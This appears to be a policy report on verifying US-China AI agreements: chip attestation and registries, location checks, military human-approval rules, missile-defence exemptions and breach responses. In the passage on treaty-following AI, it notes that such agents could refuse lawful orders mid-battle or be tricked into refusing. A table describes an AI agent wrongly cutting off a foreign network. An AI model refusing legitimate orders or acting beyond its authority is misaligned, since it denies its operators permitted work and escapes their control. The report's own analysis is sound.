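| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Could start immediately with political support | Access to its data centres |
| Registry of chip owners and locations | Less than a year | Information on who owns its chips and where they are |
| Secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it | One to two years to develop for location checks, then about a year to produce and fit | Temporary physical access to its chips |
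| Secure location reporting by the AI chip itself | At least two years | The chip's approximate location |
| AI systems that refuse to help break an agreement | A few years of research for current systems, possibly much more for future ones | Some control over how its AI systems behave |

These estimates assume strong political commitment, so the two years that have passed since then don't mean that the two-year technologies are ready.

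### Proving what a chip did without disclosing the model

A company might want to prove that it kept to a training limit without handing over its model. Its chips could produce signed evidence of their work, which engineers call attestation. Baker and colleagues outline a procedure that would go roughly like this:

1. The company's engineers label each job as training or as the use of an existing model. They also declare where in the chips' memory the model and data will be.
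2. The chips start with system software that both governments have examined. The software compares the labels with the code and with what the chips actually do.
3. The software counts the operations and runs any required safety tests, using Confidential Computing to keep the model hidden.
4. The chips sign a short certificate with a secret key. It might record that the job was training, that it used fewer than 10²⁴ operations and that the model passed its tests. It could also include a hash, a short code computed from the model, which changes if anyone alters the model but can't be used to reconstruct it.
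5. Inspectors check the signature and look for missing certificates. They can compare the certificates with a count that the chips keep in secure storage, or add up the chip-days to see whether any are unexplained.

Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and its certificates cover 27,000 of June's 30,000 chip-days. The missing 3,000 are about a tenth of what a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs, so the same gap every month would add up to a full run in just under ten months. Inspectors therefore have to track the running total of unexplained computing as well as the amount in each report.

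The hash would also help inspectors check which model a company is serving. If each answer came with a certificate containing the tested model's hash, the company couldn't pass the tests with one model and give users another.

Current chips fall well short of this. According to *5G CATS* (2026), Nvidia's attestation service confirms which firmware a chip is running and whether Confidential Computing is on, but not where the chip is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attesting to workloads on AI chips still needs research and development before regulators or treaty inspectors could use it. The procedure also depends on keeping the key secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign false certificates.

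If inspectors don't trust the company's chips, they can check its declarations on their own chips. The company saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and inspectors re-run randomly chosen segments of the training to see whether they get approximately the same results. The inspecting state would supply and secure the computers. To protect the model, the inspected state would guard the room and control everything that left it, so that only the verdict got out. A company might still be able to fake a training record that passes, and researchers have not settled which further tests would rule this out.

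### What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP looks like from outside

Inspectors' chances of finding a prohibited training run depend heavily on how many chips it needs. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 might achieve in practice.

1. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds.
2. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so this is about 29,000 chip-days.
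3. With 1,000 chips, the run takes 29 days.

An H100 can draw up to 700 watts. On the rough assumption that the rest of the server, the network and cooling need another 700 watts per chip, 1,000 chips would need 1.4 megawatts, about the average consumption of 1,200 American homes. An efficient data centre would need less.

The table compares this run with larger and smaller clusters, including one of 16 H100-equivalents, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for remote access to more than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

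| Chips in the cluster | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Approximate power draw | Why this size matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 22 kilowatts | The most that the draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities |
| 750 | 39 days | 1.1 megawatts | Approximate licensing threshold in the American rule |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1.4 megawatts | The example above |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 7 megawatts | Scher and Thiergart's example of a site that could join others in a larger run |
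| 50,000 | 14 hours | 70 megawatts | Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centres may work above this size |

The time for 16 chips is longer than the four years given earlier because this example assumes slower chips.

Satellite images may reveal the extensive cooling and electrical equipment that a 70-megawatt site needs, and infrared images may show its heat. But a 1.4-megawatt cluster could occupy part of an ordinary commercial building. Even when analysts recognise a data centre, they can't see what kind of chips are inside. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centres worldwide, only a small fraction of which probably contain AI chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers, partly because a state could build underground or underwater.

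Clusters that each stay within the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips could together carry out a training run that needs 1,000 chips for a month. Sixty-three such clusters would contain just over 1,000 chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so all 63 clusters would cost roughly $32 million, which any large state could afford. If developers could link them over the internet without losing speed, they could finish the run in 29 days with no site drawing more than 22 kilowatts. The links would slow the work today, but Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of distributed training to improve. They therefore recommend tracking chips rather than relying on searches for suspicious buildings.

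A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is also low for the system that Baker and colleagues describe. Two thousand chips running for 60 days could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and that is near the bottom of the range they set out to monitor. Their technical layers would suit a looser cap better, because an error of a few hundred chips would matter less.

### Counting chips and checking where they are

A chip registry lists each chip's owner and location, and owners update it when they sell or move chips. New chips are easier to register because, according to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Governments would also have to find millions of chips that companies have already bought. The rules must define which chips count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys ways to check agreements, covers specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards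 could be used to break one. A state could declare every chip the rules cover and still have computing power that the registry misses.

Inspectors can't examine every chip, so they would check a random sample. Suppose a state has registered a million chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them, enough for the run in the example. Each randomly chosen chip has a 0.1 per cent chance of being missing. The chance of finding at least one missing chip in *n* checks is 1 − 0.999*ⁿ*, so inspectors need about 3,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance. If the state had moved 50,000 chips, about 60 checks would be enough.

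In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest a way to do such checks without visiting every site. The US government would ask owners to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy or other American office within 24 to 48 hours, and would investigate if a chip wasn't delivered. If there were a million chips, 3,000 requests a year would affect 0.3 per cent of them. They cite a study of one American computing centre that replaced about 0.45 per cent of its chips each year because of faults, so the disruption should be tolerable. A rival would probably want a neutral delivery site, and would need to be sure that nobody altered its chips there.

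Inspectors can see more by visiting a data centre, but they can still be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme replaced equipment already sent to China with non-working replica servers that had manufacturer labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors therefore need to switch machines on and test them as well as read the labels.

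Verifiers can also check a chip's location remotely by timing its reply to a message. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. Light in optical fibre travels roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip takes at least 3 milliseconds. If the chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip has moved, because network congestion can also cause delays.

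Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. But the method works only when chips are switched on and online, so it can't detect smuggling in transit or locate chips in a secret, disconnected cluster. Someone who controls the network or a landmark server may also be able to distort the timing.

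A device with a stolen key could answer a location check in another's place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences, which the maker would record before sale. Inspectors could then check that a reply came from the right chip. A government worried about revealing military targets might prefer a design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), in which the device would measure its own distance from a landmark and certify only that it was inside an allowed area.

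None of these checks finds a chip that was never registered. Avellar and Grunewald point to Iraq, where nuclear inspectors concentrated on individual facilities and missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The International Atomic Energy Agency later began to assess each state's nuclear activities as a whole. An AI inspectorate would similarly have to compare its registry with factory output, imports, electricity use and intelligence reports.

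Hidden chips can also help a state misuse the ones it has declared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that developers could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster, then use a monitored cluster for the larger training run. Inspectors might find that the run stayed within its compute limit but miss the forbidden research behind it, so they may need to ask where a new training method came from.

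### Checking who has access

Chips can pass a location check even when limits on who uses them are failing. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a workaround in which Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. The chips may then be where their licence requires, while the people using them are somewhere else.

Customer identification means finding out who a buyer is and who ultimately owns it. Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to search corporate filings for hidden owners before shipping chips. This may expose a front company, but it can't show what the buyer does with the chips after delivery.

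Cloud records can fill part of the gap. An auditor could check whether the computing power a provider supplies to each customer fits that customer's contract and business. A small online shop that rented 1,000 AI chips for a month would need to explain why, since that is enough to complete the run in the example. The audit would reveal commercially sensitive information about customers. It could also miss a customer who split the work between several providers, unless auditors combined the providers' records.

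Avellar and Grunewald rate physical inspections, return requests and timing checks as highly effective. They rate customer identification and cloud audits as medium, and comparisons of a customer's stated purpose with its usual business as low. An agreement that limits where chips may go will therefore be easier to check than one that limits who may use them or why.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can identify account holders, keep logs and close accounts. But a customer can pass the model's answers on to someone else, so the account holder may not be the real user. Sharing the logs with a rival government would also reveal what people had asked the model. Inspectors could instead receive totals by country and type of customer and check a sample of accounts. This would protect most users' privacy, though it might miss someone with a convincing false identity.

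These checks stop working once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads them can copy and run the model without an account, and the developer can't delete those copies. The weights of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are both public. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. OpenAI designed it to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip, so even a ban on unmonitored clusters of more than 16 chips would not stop people from using it.

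Scher and Thiergart suggest that if a model's use needs monitoring, its developer could keep the weights in secure data centres and watch those sites closely. Governments would have to agree on this before the model is released, because a later limit could cover only new models and updates.

### What companies and researchers have tried

Several of these methods have been tried, mostly with the cooperation of whoever owned the equipment. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot of confidential safety evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current that an Nvidia H200 drew during training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work. Some recordings included training hidden inside a declared service. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates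 for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested whether signal delays could disprove false claims about the location of rented chips.

The largest deployment is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a commercial tool introduced in 2025 that reports on customers' chips. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool to verify which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips.

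| Method | What people have tried | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential Computing for model tests | UK pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined | Whether it would withstand a state that controlled the chips |
| Location checks by signal delay | Prototype on H100s and tests on rented chips | Whether rivals would accept each other's landmark servers and trust the replies |
| Chip identity and location reports | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Whether they would work without a cooperative owner and a trusted manufacturer |
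| Power sensors | Laboratory measurements on an H200 | Whether they can account for a whole data centre |
| Network taps | Research on recording a cluster's traffic | Whether inspectors can turn the recording into proof of what the cluster did |

American companies disagree with some lawmakers about whether location checks are ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements of the proposed Chip Security Act new, unproven and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays his account from MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed it. It also reports that the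 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that signal-based checks were the cheapest option in the bill.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law objects in *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* that location technology can be brittle and is untested at scale. Nvidia's rollout of Fleet Intelligence weakens the objection about scale, but it doesn't show that the technology would work against a determined cheater, because Fleet Intelligence began as software that customers chose to install.

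The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced chips and tell the government if they suspected diversion. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also have accepted periodic site audits or certifications by American companies. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence legislation, according to unnamed people quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed it. The law would be a poor test of a mutual agreement because it would give Washington evidence about exported chips but give Beijing none about chips in the United States.

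The United States and China do not appear to have tested any of the hardware methods together. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, followed by attempts to defeat the equipment. The two governments could start with a small cluster that contained no valuable models. One side would run both permitted and prohibited jobs, and the other would try to tell them apart with its own sensors. They would then swap roles. If the sensors kept missing jobs below a certain size, negotiators would know not to rely on them to verify a limit that low.

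## Agreeing and checking limits on military use

Inspectors can count an army's chips to learn how much computing power it has, but the count won't show them whether officers or programs choose its targets. The United States and China have twice said that people should stay involved in such decisions, in 2024 about nuclear weapons and in 2026 about military action more broadly, but they didn't announce a way to verify this either time.

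### The statements of 2024 and 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in nearly the same words. The promise covers the decision but not the warning systems and analysis behind it, so a leader could keep it while acting on a false alarm from an AI system. Both governments also gave up little by making it, because neither had expressed any wish to let a machine decide.

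The Shenzhen understanding covers far more but has much less text. The day after Trump met Xi on 19 November 2026, Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI. He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he also worded it differently in the same interview, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

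The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. According to Global Times (2026), which relays the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That sentence doesn't mention weapons or armed forces, and it records what Xi proposed, whereas the 2024 texts recorded what both leaders had affirmed. Rediff (2026), also citing Xinhua, has "security risks" where Global Times has "safety risks". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either, so the risks could be accidents, attacks or both.

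No joint text on military AI seems to have appeared by early December, nor any White House text on the Shenzhen meeting. The White House did publish a fact sheet on the September summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

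The leaders could have put something in writing about AI, since Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a four-point declaration during the same trip. The American and Chinese versions matched except in how they translated Xi's title, according to Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026). In one point, the leaders repeat that a nuclear war must never be fought and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but none of the four points covers AI.

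The American and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen are compatible, but only Bessent's contains a military limit. Beijing could later deny having promised anything about weapons without contradicting its own readout.

### What the words leave undefined

| Words | What they leave open | How a dispute could start |
|---|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved" | Whether a person approves each attack, sets rules beforehand or only watches | An officer approves 500 AI-chosen targets at once, and the rival calls the attack automatic |
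| "any military decisions" | Whether intelligence, supply and cyber defence count | An AI agent cuts off a foreign network that it has wrongly identified as hostile |
| "that SI makes" | Whether the limit covers software that only recommends | A state insists that its officers decide, although they accept every recommendation |
| "autonomous" | Whether a weapon counts if someone can switch it off | A drone picks its own target while an operator watches and does nothing |
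| "major" | Whether the test is deaths, the type of target or the risk of escalation | A drone sinks a patrol boat, and only the victim considers that major |
| "launched" | Whether approval at the start covers everything that follows | An officer sends out 100 drones, which choose their own targets for two days |
| "under human control" (Chinese account) | Whether general authority over a system is enough | A general who can shut down a network claims to control every strike it makes |

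Bessent's versions also conflict. A minor drone strike with no human involved would break the rule on "any military decisions" but not the rules on "major" actions. A government accused of a breach would naturally choose the version it had followed.

The word "autonomous" may cause the most trouble because the two governments already use it differently. The Pentagon's directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. China's papers for the United Nations talks describe a much smaller group of unacceptable weapons, whose features include being impossible to stop once started. A drone with an off switch could therefore be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition and fall outside China's unacceptable group. Both governments could promise to ban autonomous weapons and go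 on using that drone, each thinking the other had agreed to its own definition.

The word "involved" is nearly as weak. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the system and fired, killing both airmen. People were involved, but they did little to check the system's identification. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could also come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

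Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their officials could settle much of the table with a one-sentence rule, such as requiring an identified officer to approve each target before any weapon fires at it. That rule would also forbid the automatic missile defences that both navies already have, so it would need revising almost at once.

### Talks with more countries at the table

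Multilateral talks have produced many statements on human control, but none that binds the United States and China. The American government launched a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China. It asks states to test military AI thoroughly, train the people who use it and be able to switch off systems that misbehave. The February 2023 version also called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions. The version that states endorsed that November left this out, but the later promise between Biden and Xi restored it for their two countries.

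In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration of principles. The United States and China declined to sign. UN General Assembly resolution 80/58, from December 2025, covers military AI, including uses other than weapons, and provided for informal exchanges in Geneva. Like other such resolutions, it is a non-binding recommendation.

The talks with the best chance of producing law take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. An expert group spent three years on lethal autonomous weapons and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. Its earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention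 in those tasks. This description is closer to the Pentagon's definition than to China's, but the group accepted it only provisionally.

The treaty's review conference in November then had to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. A clear majority initially supported a protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and by about two on Saturday morning it was an "instrument" with no settled legal force. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". Ninety minutes later, both phrases had been removed and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

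Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account of the closed meeting is second-hand. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) confirms that the result was softened and that activists blamed Russia and the United States. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more hopeful. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), she points out that the experts have two years to develop the instrument and may still recommend a binding protocol.

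The conference also exposed a weakness in relying on reviews to keep a limit up to date. Løvold reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and Nakamitsu regretted that procedural disagreements had kept states from reviewing how well they were implementing the existing convention. If every party must approve the agenda, any one party can prevent the review. A future AI agreement could avoid this by setting the review agenda in its own text.

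States that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. But the major military powers could stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with both earlier treaties.

### Why use is harder to check than hardware

Unlike a chip, a weapon's software can be changed the same night inspectors leave. An engineer could remove the step that requires permission before a drone fires, then send the update to thousands of drones. If inspectors had tested one of those drones the day before, their results would not show how the drones behave after the update.

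Removing human approval may not even require an update, because many weapons have a setting that lets them run with or without it. These weapons look the same from outside in both modes, and a strike seldom shows which mode was used. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

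If inspectors see in peacetime that a drone is set to require human approval, that is weak evidence that the army will keep the setting in war, when it has more reason to change it. If an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, the owner can either lose the drone or let it choose targets itself. An army that had followed the approval rule for ten years could therefore abandon it within an hour of the first jamming.

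Inspection could also make an attack on the inspected state more likely to succeed. To prove that people approve each strike, a state might have to show which communications link carries the approval, how long the operator takes and who replaces a dead commander. An enemy would then know what to jam and whom to kill. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is acute here because the human role that a state has to prove is also a weak point.

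### Ways of checking a human-approval rule

**Observable features.** The negotiators of SALT II faced a similar problem because a missile with one warhead can look like a missile with several. They adopted a counting rule: once a state had tested a type of missile with several independently targeted warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. An AI agreement could count a whole type of drone as autonomous after a single test in which one operated without human approval. This would remove the need to inspect each drone, but a state could test the software unseen in a simulator. A strict version might also count almost every modern drone as autonomous.

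States could limit range or flight time instead, because these determine how much harm an unsupervised weapon can do. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for 20 minutes can't get much more than 33 kilometres from its launch point, whether a person or software chooses its target. Analysts can estimate its range from its size and from tests. But the limit would weaken drones under full human control just as much, and armies want the range.

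**Declared procedures.** Each state could publish who may approve an attack, what that person must see first and when approval lapses. The Pentagon already publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but not approval of every strike. Declarations would reveal, before a crisis, whether states disagree about what it means for a human to be "involved." They can't show that soldiers follow the published procedures, and secret orders may differ. But an officer who sees a secret order that contradicts a published one knows something is wrong, which makes a leak more likely.

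**Records examined after an incident.** *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposes a way to limit what records reveal. A state would keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and did. It would send an international body only a hash of the record, the kind of short code that inspectors could also use to identify an AI model. If someone later challenged an attack, the state would open that record and keep the rest secret, and inspectors would check that the opened record matched its hash.

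The record could show how quickly an officer approved strikes, as well as whether the officer approved them. If an officer approved 90 strikes in 30 minutes, each got an average of 20 seconds, and the other side could reasonably ask what the officer had considered. The other side could also check for missing records. If a state submitted 180 hashes in a month when its enemy counted 200 drone attacks, it would have to explain the missing 20, although in a war the two might also disagree about the count.

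The hash would expose later tampering, but it wouldn't prove that the record was true when it was made. Software could generate a fake approval along with the attack. The state might also refuse to open a record that revealed a secret sensor, and the other side couldn't tell whether it was protecting the sensor or hiding a violation. Even so, this option seems the most useful of the five for a human-approval rule, because it provides a record of a real attack and requires the state to reveal secrets about only that attack.

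States could invite foreign officers to exercises to watch a unit identify a target, ask for approval and hold its fire when the answer is no. European states, the United States and Russia have long invited observers to large exercises under the Vienna Document, a set of political commitments on military openness. The usual threshold for inviting observers is 13,000 troops. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 for their Zapad exercise in 2017, just below the threshold, while several Western governments estimated far more.

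The hosts of an exercise also control what observers see, because they choose the software, the operators and the day. The exercise would be more convincing if observers could choose when to jam the link or introduce a civilian vehicle, but the hosts would then reveal how their system copes under attack. At best, observers learn that the unit can operate with human approval, but they can't tell whether it always will.

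**Agents that refuse.** *Treaty-Following AI* (Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that refuse orders that would breach a chosen treaty. For example, an agent that plans air strikes would not pass a target to a drone without an officer's approval. Part of the checking would then happen inside the system, even when no inspector is present. This could also help a state that wants to comply but can't supervise every commander.

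The proposal faces serious objections. Whoever controls the model can retrain it or swap it for one that obeys, so a rival would need proof of which model is running, and the hardware for such proof isn't ready. The agent may not know enough to tell a breach from a lawful act. It could also refuse a lawful order in the middle of a battle, and an enemy might learn to provoke refusals with false information. Armies are unlikely to welcome that. In the papers that The Intercept obtained, the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates", nearly the opposite of what the proposal needs. For now, the proposal looks more practical for office systems that draft plans and check them against a treaty than for weapons.

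### What an unchecked promise is worth

A promise needs less checking when a state would gain little by breaking it. In the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, a state that cheats alone gets 5, while each state gets 3 if both show restraint, so detection matters. If the lone cheater got only 2, keeping the promise would be better even if nobody could discover a breach. The 2024 nuclear statement is probably close to the second case. Letting a machine launch nuclear weapons would save minutes but risk an accidental war, and leaders have their own reasons to keep that decision.

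Ordinary combat is closer to the first case because speed wins engagements. Bessent's claim that competition over AI would not affect the understanding is hard to accept for tactical weapons, where the competition is partly about acting faster than the enemy. Liao told VOA that China's army has sought AI for this purpose. An unchecked promise is therefore weakest in fast, small engagements, where armies have the most reason to take people out of decisions.

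Even there, a public promise can change what a government does, because officials can cite it when they write training manuals, set requirements for a new drone or object to a contract. If companies build the approval step into thousands of weapons, removing it later takes work and more people know about it. After an accident, other countries can also judge the government by its promise without first having to argue that human approval should matter.

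In 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed not to target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other's countries. Neither side could check whether the other had complied, and crews could have changed the targets quickly. The pledge did little to prevent a deliberate attack, but it was easy to make and signalled that neither side expected one.

The main danger is that a state might trust an unverified promise and remove its own automatic defences while its rival keeps them. The risk may also be uneven, because a secret breach by the United States seems more likely to reach the press than one by China. Both problems are manageable if neither state gives up anything it would badly need if the other were lying. The nuclear promise meets that condition, but a ban on all autonomous weapons would not.

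### Exempting missile defence

Suppose States A and B have agreed that an identified officer must approve every target before a weapon fires. A year later, State A wants an exemption for missile defence. Its reason is a matter of seconds:

1. A ship's radar detects a missile just above the sea 30 kilometres away, flying at 1,000 metres a second. It will arrive in 30 seconds.
2. The system needs 10 seconds to confirm what it has seen, and the interceptor needs another 10 to reach the missile at a safe distance.
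3. The officer has 10 seconds left. If five missiles arrive together, that is 2 seconds for each.

A slower cruise missile, flying at 250 metres a second, would take 120 seconds to arrive. On the same assumptions, that would leave the officer 100 seconds. A's argument therefore supports an exemption for fast missiles, but not for everything that air defences can shoot at.

State B has good reasons to be wary. Some interceptors can also hit ships or targets on land, and Russia has fired air defence missiles at Ukrainian cities. An exemption for "missile defence systems" would let such a weapon attack targets on the ground without approval. Automatic fire could also kill a pilot, as happened in the Patriot case even with a crew involved. If A's defences improve, B's missiles also deter A less, whether or not A misuses the exemption.

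The two states could deal with most of this by defining the exemption by its target and leaving the launcher out of it.

| Part of the revision | Possible terms | Why B might accept them |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A writes 60 days ahead with the old and new wording, the types of system, the regions, the reason and an end date one year after the start | B can ask questions and warn its pilots, and the exemption ends unless both renew it |
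| Definition | Automatic fire only at an uncrewed missile already in flight towards the defended ship or site, at more than 900 metres a second; never at aircraft, satellites or anything on the ground | Crewed combat aircraft don't normally fly that fast, and B's radars can measure speed |
| Human role | A named officer switches on automatic mode for up to 12 hours and can stop it at any time | Someone remains responsible for each period of automatic fire |
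| Evidence | B's observers watch a test and choose the order and speed of the targets, some below the limit; A also sends hashes of its firing records | A can't rehearse every case, and B can ask for one record after an incident |
| Reciprocal right | B gets the same exemption on the same day, and either state may suspend its consent to the other's after an unexplained firing | Neither gains a legal advantage or has to leave the whole agreement over one incident |

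Arms control negotiators have used speed to set limits before. In 1997 American and Russian negotiators agreed to separate shorter-range missile defences from those that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted, partly by whether a state had tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second. The agreement never entered into force, but each side could hope to observe such tests, which made the limit much easier to check than a declaration about a system's purpose.

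The test in the table would show that A's system can hold its fire against slow targets, but not that A leaves this restriction on in wartime. A might also run the radar below its full range to hide what it can do. B would rely mainly on the firing records and on its own radar tracks of anything A shot down.

Suppose A's battery then destroys a crewed patrol aircraft that its software had classified as a fast missile. If the exemption covered anything the software classified as a missile, A would have complied. The definition should therefore depend on what the object actually was. A would then be in breach even if the mistake was honest, and would have to open the record and turn off automatic mode on that type of system until both sides had examined it. This gives A a reason to set the software cautiously.

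The reciprocal right may still benefit B much less than A. If A has 40 ships with automatic defences and B has five, A can automate eight times as many under the same wording. B could ask for a cap on the number of systems in automatic mode, or for an exemption of its own, perhaps against small drones attacking its bases. B would then have to give A the same kind of notice and define its exemption just as narrowly.

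## Responding to a suspected breach or a withdrawal

Most suspected breaches start with much weaker evidence than the wreckage of a patrol aircraft destroyed by an air defence battery. For example, a data centre might use more electricity than its declared work should need. The state that notices this can respond with anything from a discreet question to withdrawal from the agreement. It usually has reason to ask first, because there may be an innocent explanation.

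### From a private question to withdrawal

| Step | What the suspecting state does | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | Asks the other government for an explanation in confidence | Something it can't explain | The other side learns what the monitors can see |
| Consultative body | Takes the matter to a standing commission of both states' experts | An unsatisfactory answer | The breach continues during the talks |
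| Inspection request | Asks to visit a named site by a set date | A location and a reason | The other side refuses in order to protect an unrelated secret |
| Proportionate countermeasure | Withholds something of similar value and says what would restore it | Good evidence of a breach | The other side retaliates |
| Suspension | Stops performing some or all of its obligations but stays in the agreement | Strong evidence of a serious breach | If the accusation is wrong, the accuser is the one in breach |
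| Withdrawal | Gives notice under the exit clause | Usually no breach, only a reason that the clause accepts | The inspections end along with the limit |

Private complaints have sometimes worked well. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission to handle complaints about their first nuclear arms agreements. Soviet delegates objected to American shelters that hid missile silos from satellites, and the United States cut the shelters' size by about half in 1977. In 1976 the Soviet Union told the commission that it was late in dismantling some old launchers, then finished the work within months.

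An inspection request is a bigger step because it amounts to an accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another member's territory, but no state used this right in the convention's first 25 years. A yearly quota of inspections that need no justification would make each one less insulting. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arms, allowed 18 a year.

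A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state uses to make another state stop breaking its obligations. Under rules the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, it must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it may not involve force. If State A stopped sending its chip registry to State B, B could withhold its own until A resumed. B would find it harder to justify exceeding the training cap, because it couldn't undo what it learned from the extra training.

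### When a breach justifies suspension

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets a state suspend or end a treaty over another party's breach only if the breach is material. The British text published by the FCDO defines a material breach as repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. Training a model far above an agreed cap would qualify, but sending a report two days late probably wouldn't, although the other state could still respond with a countermeasure.

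When a treaty has two parties, the injured state may suspend or end all or part of it. If there are more parties, everyone except the violator must agree to end it. A state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Breaching an AI cap would probably do this, because a state can't limit its training towards one country but not another.

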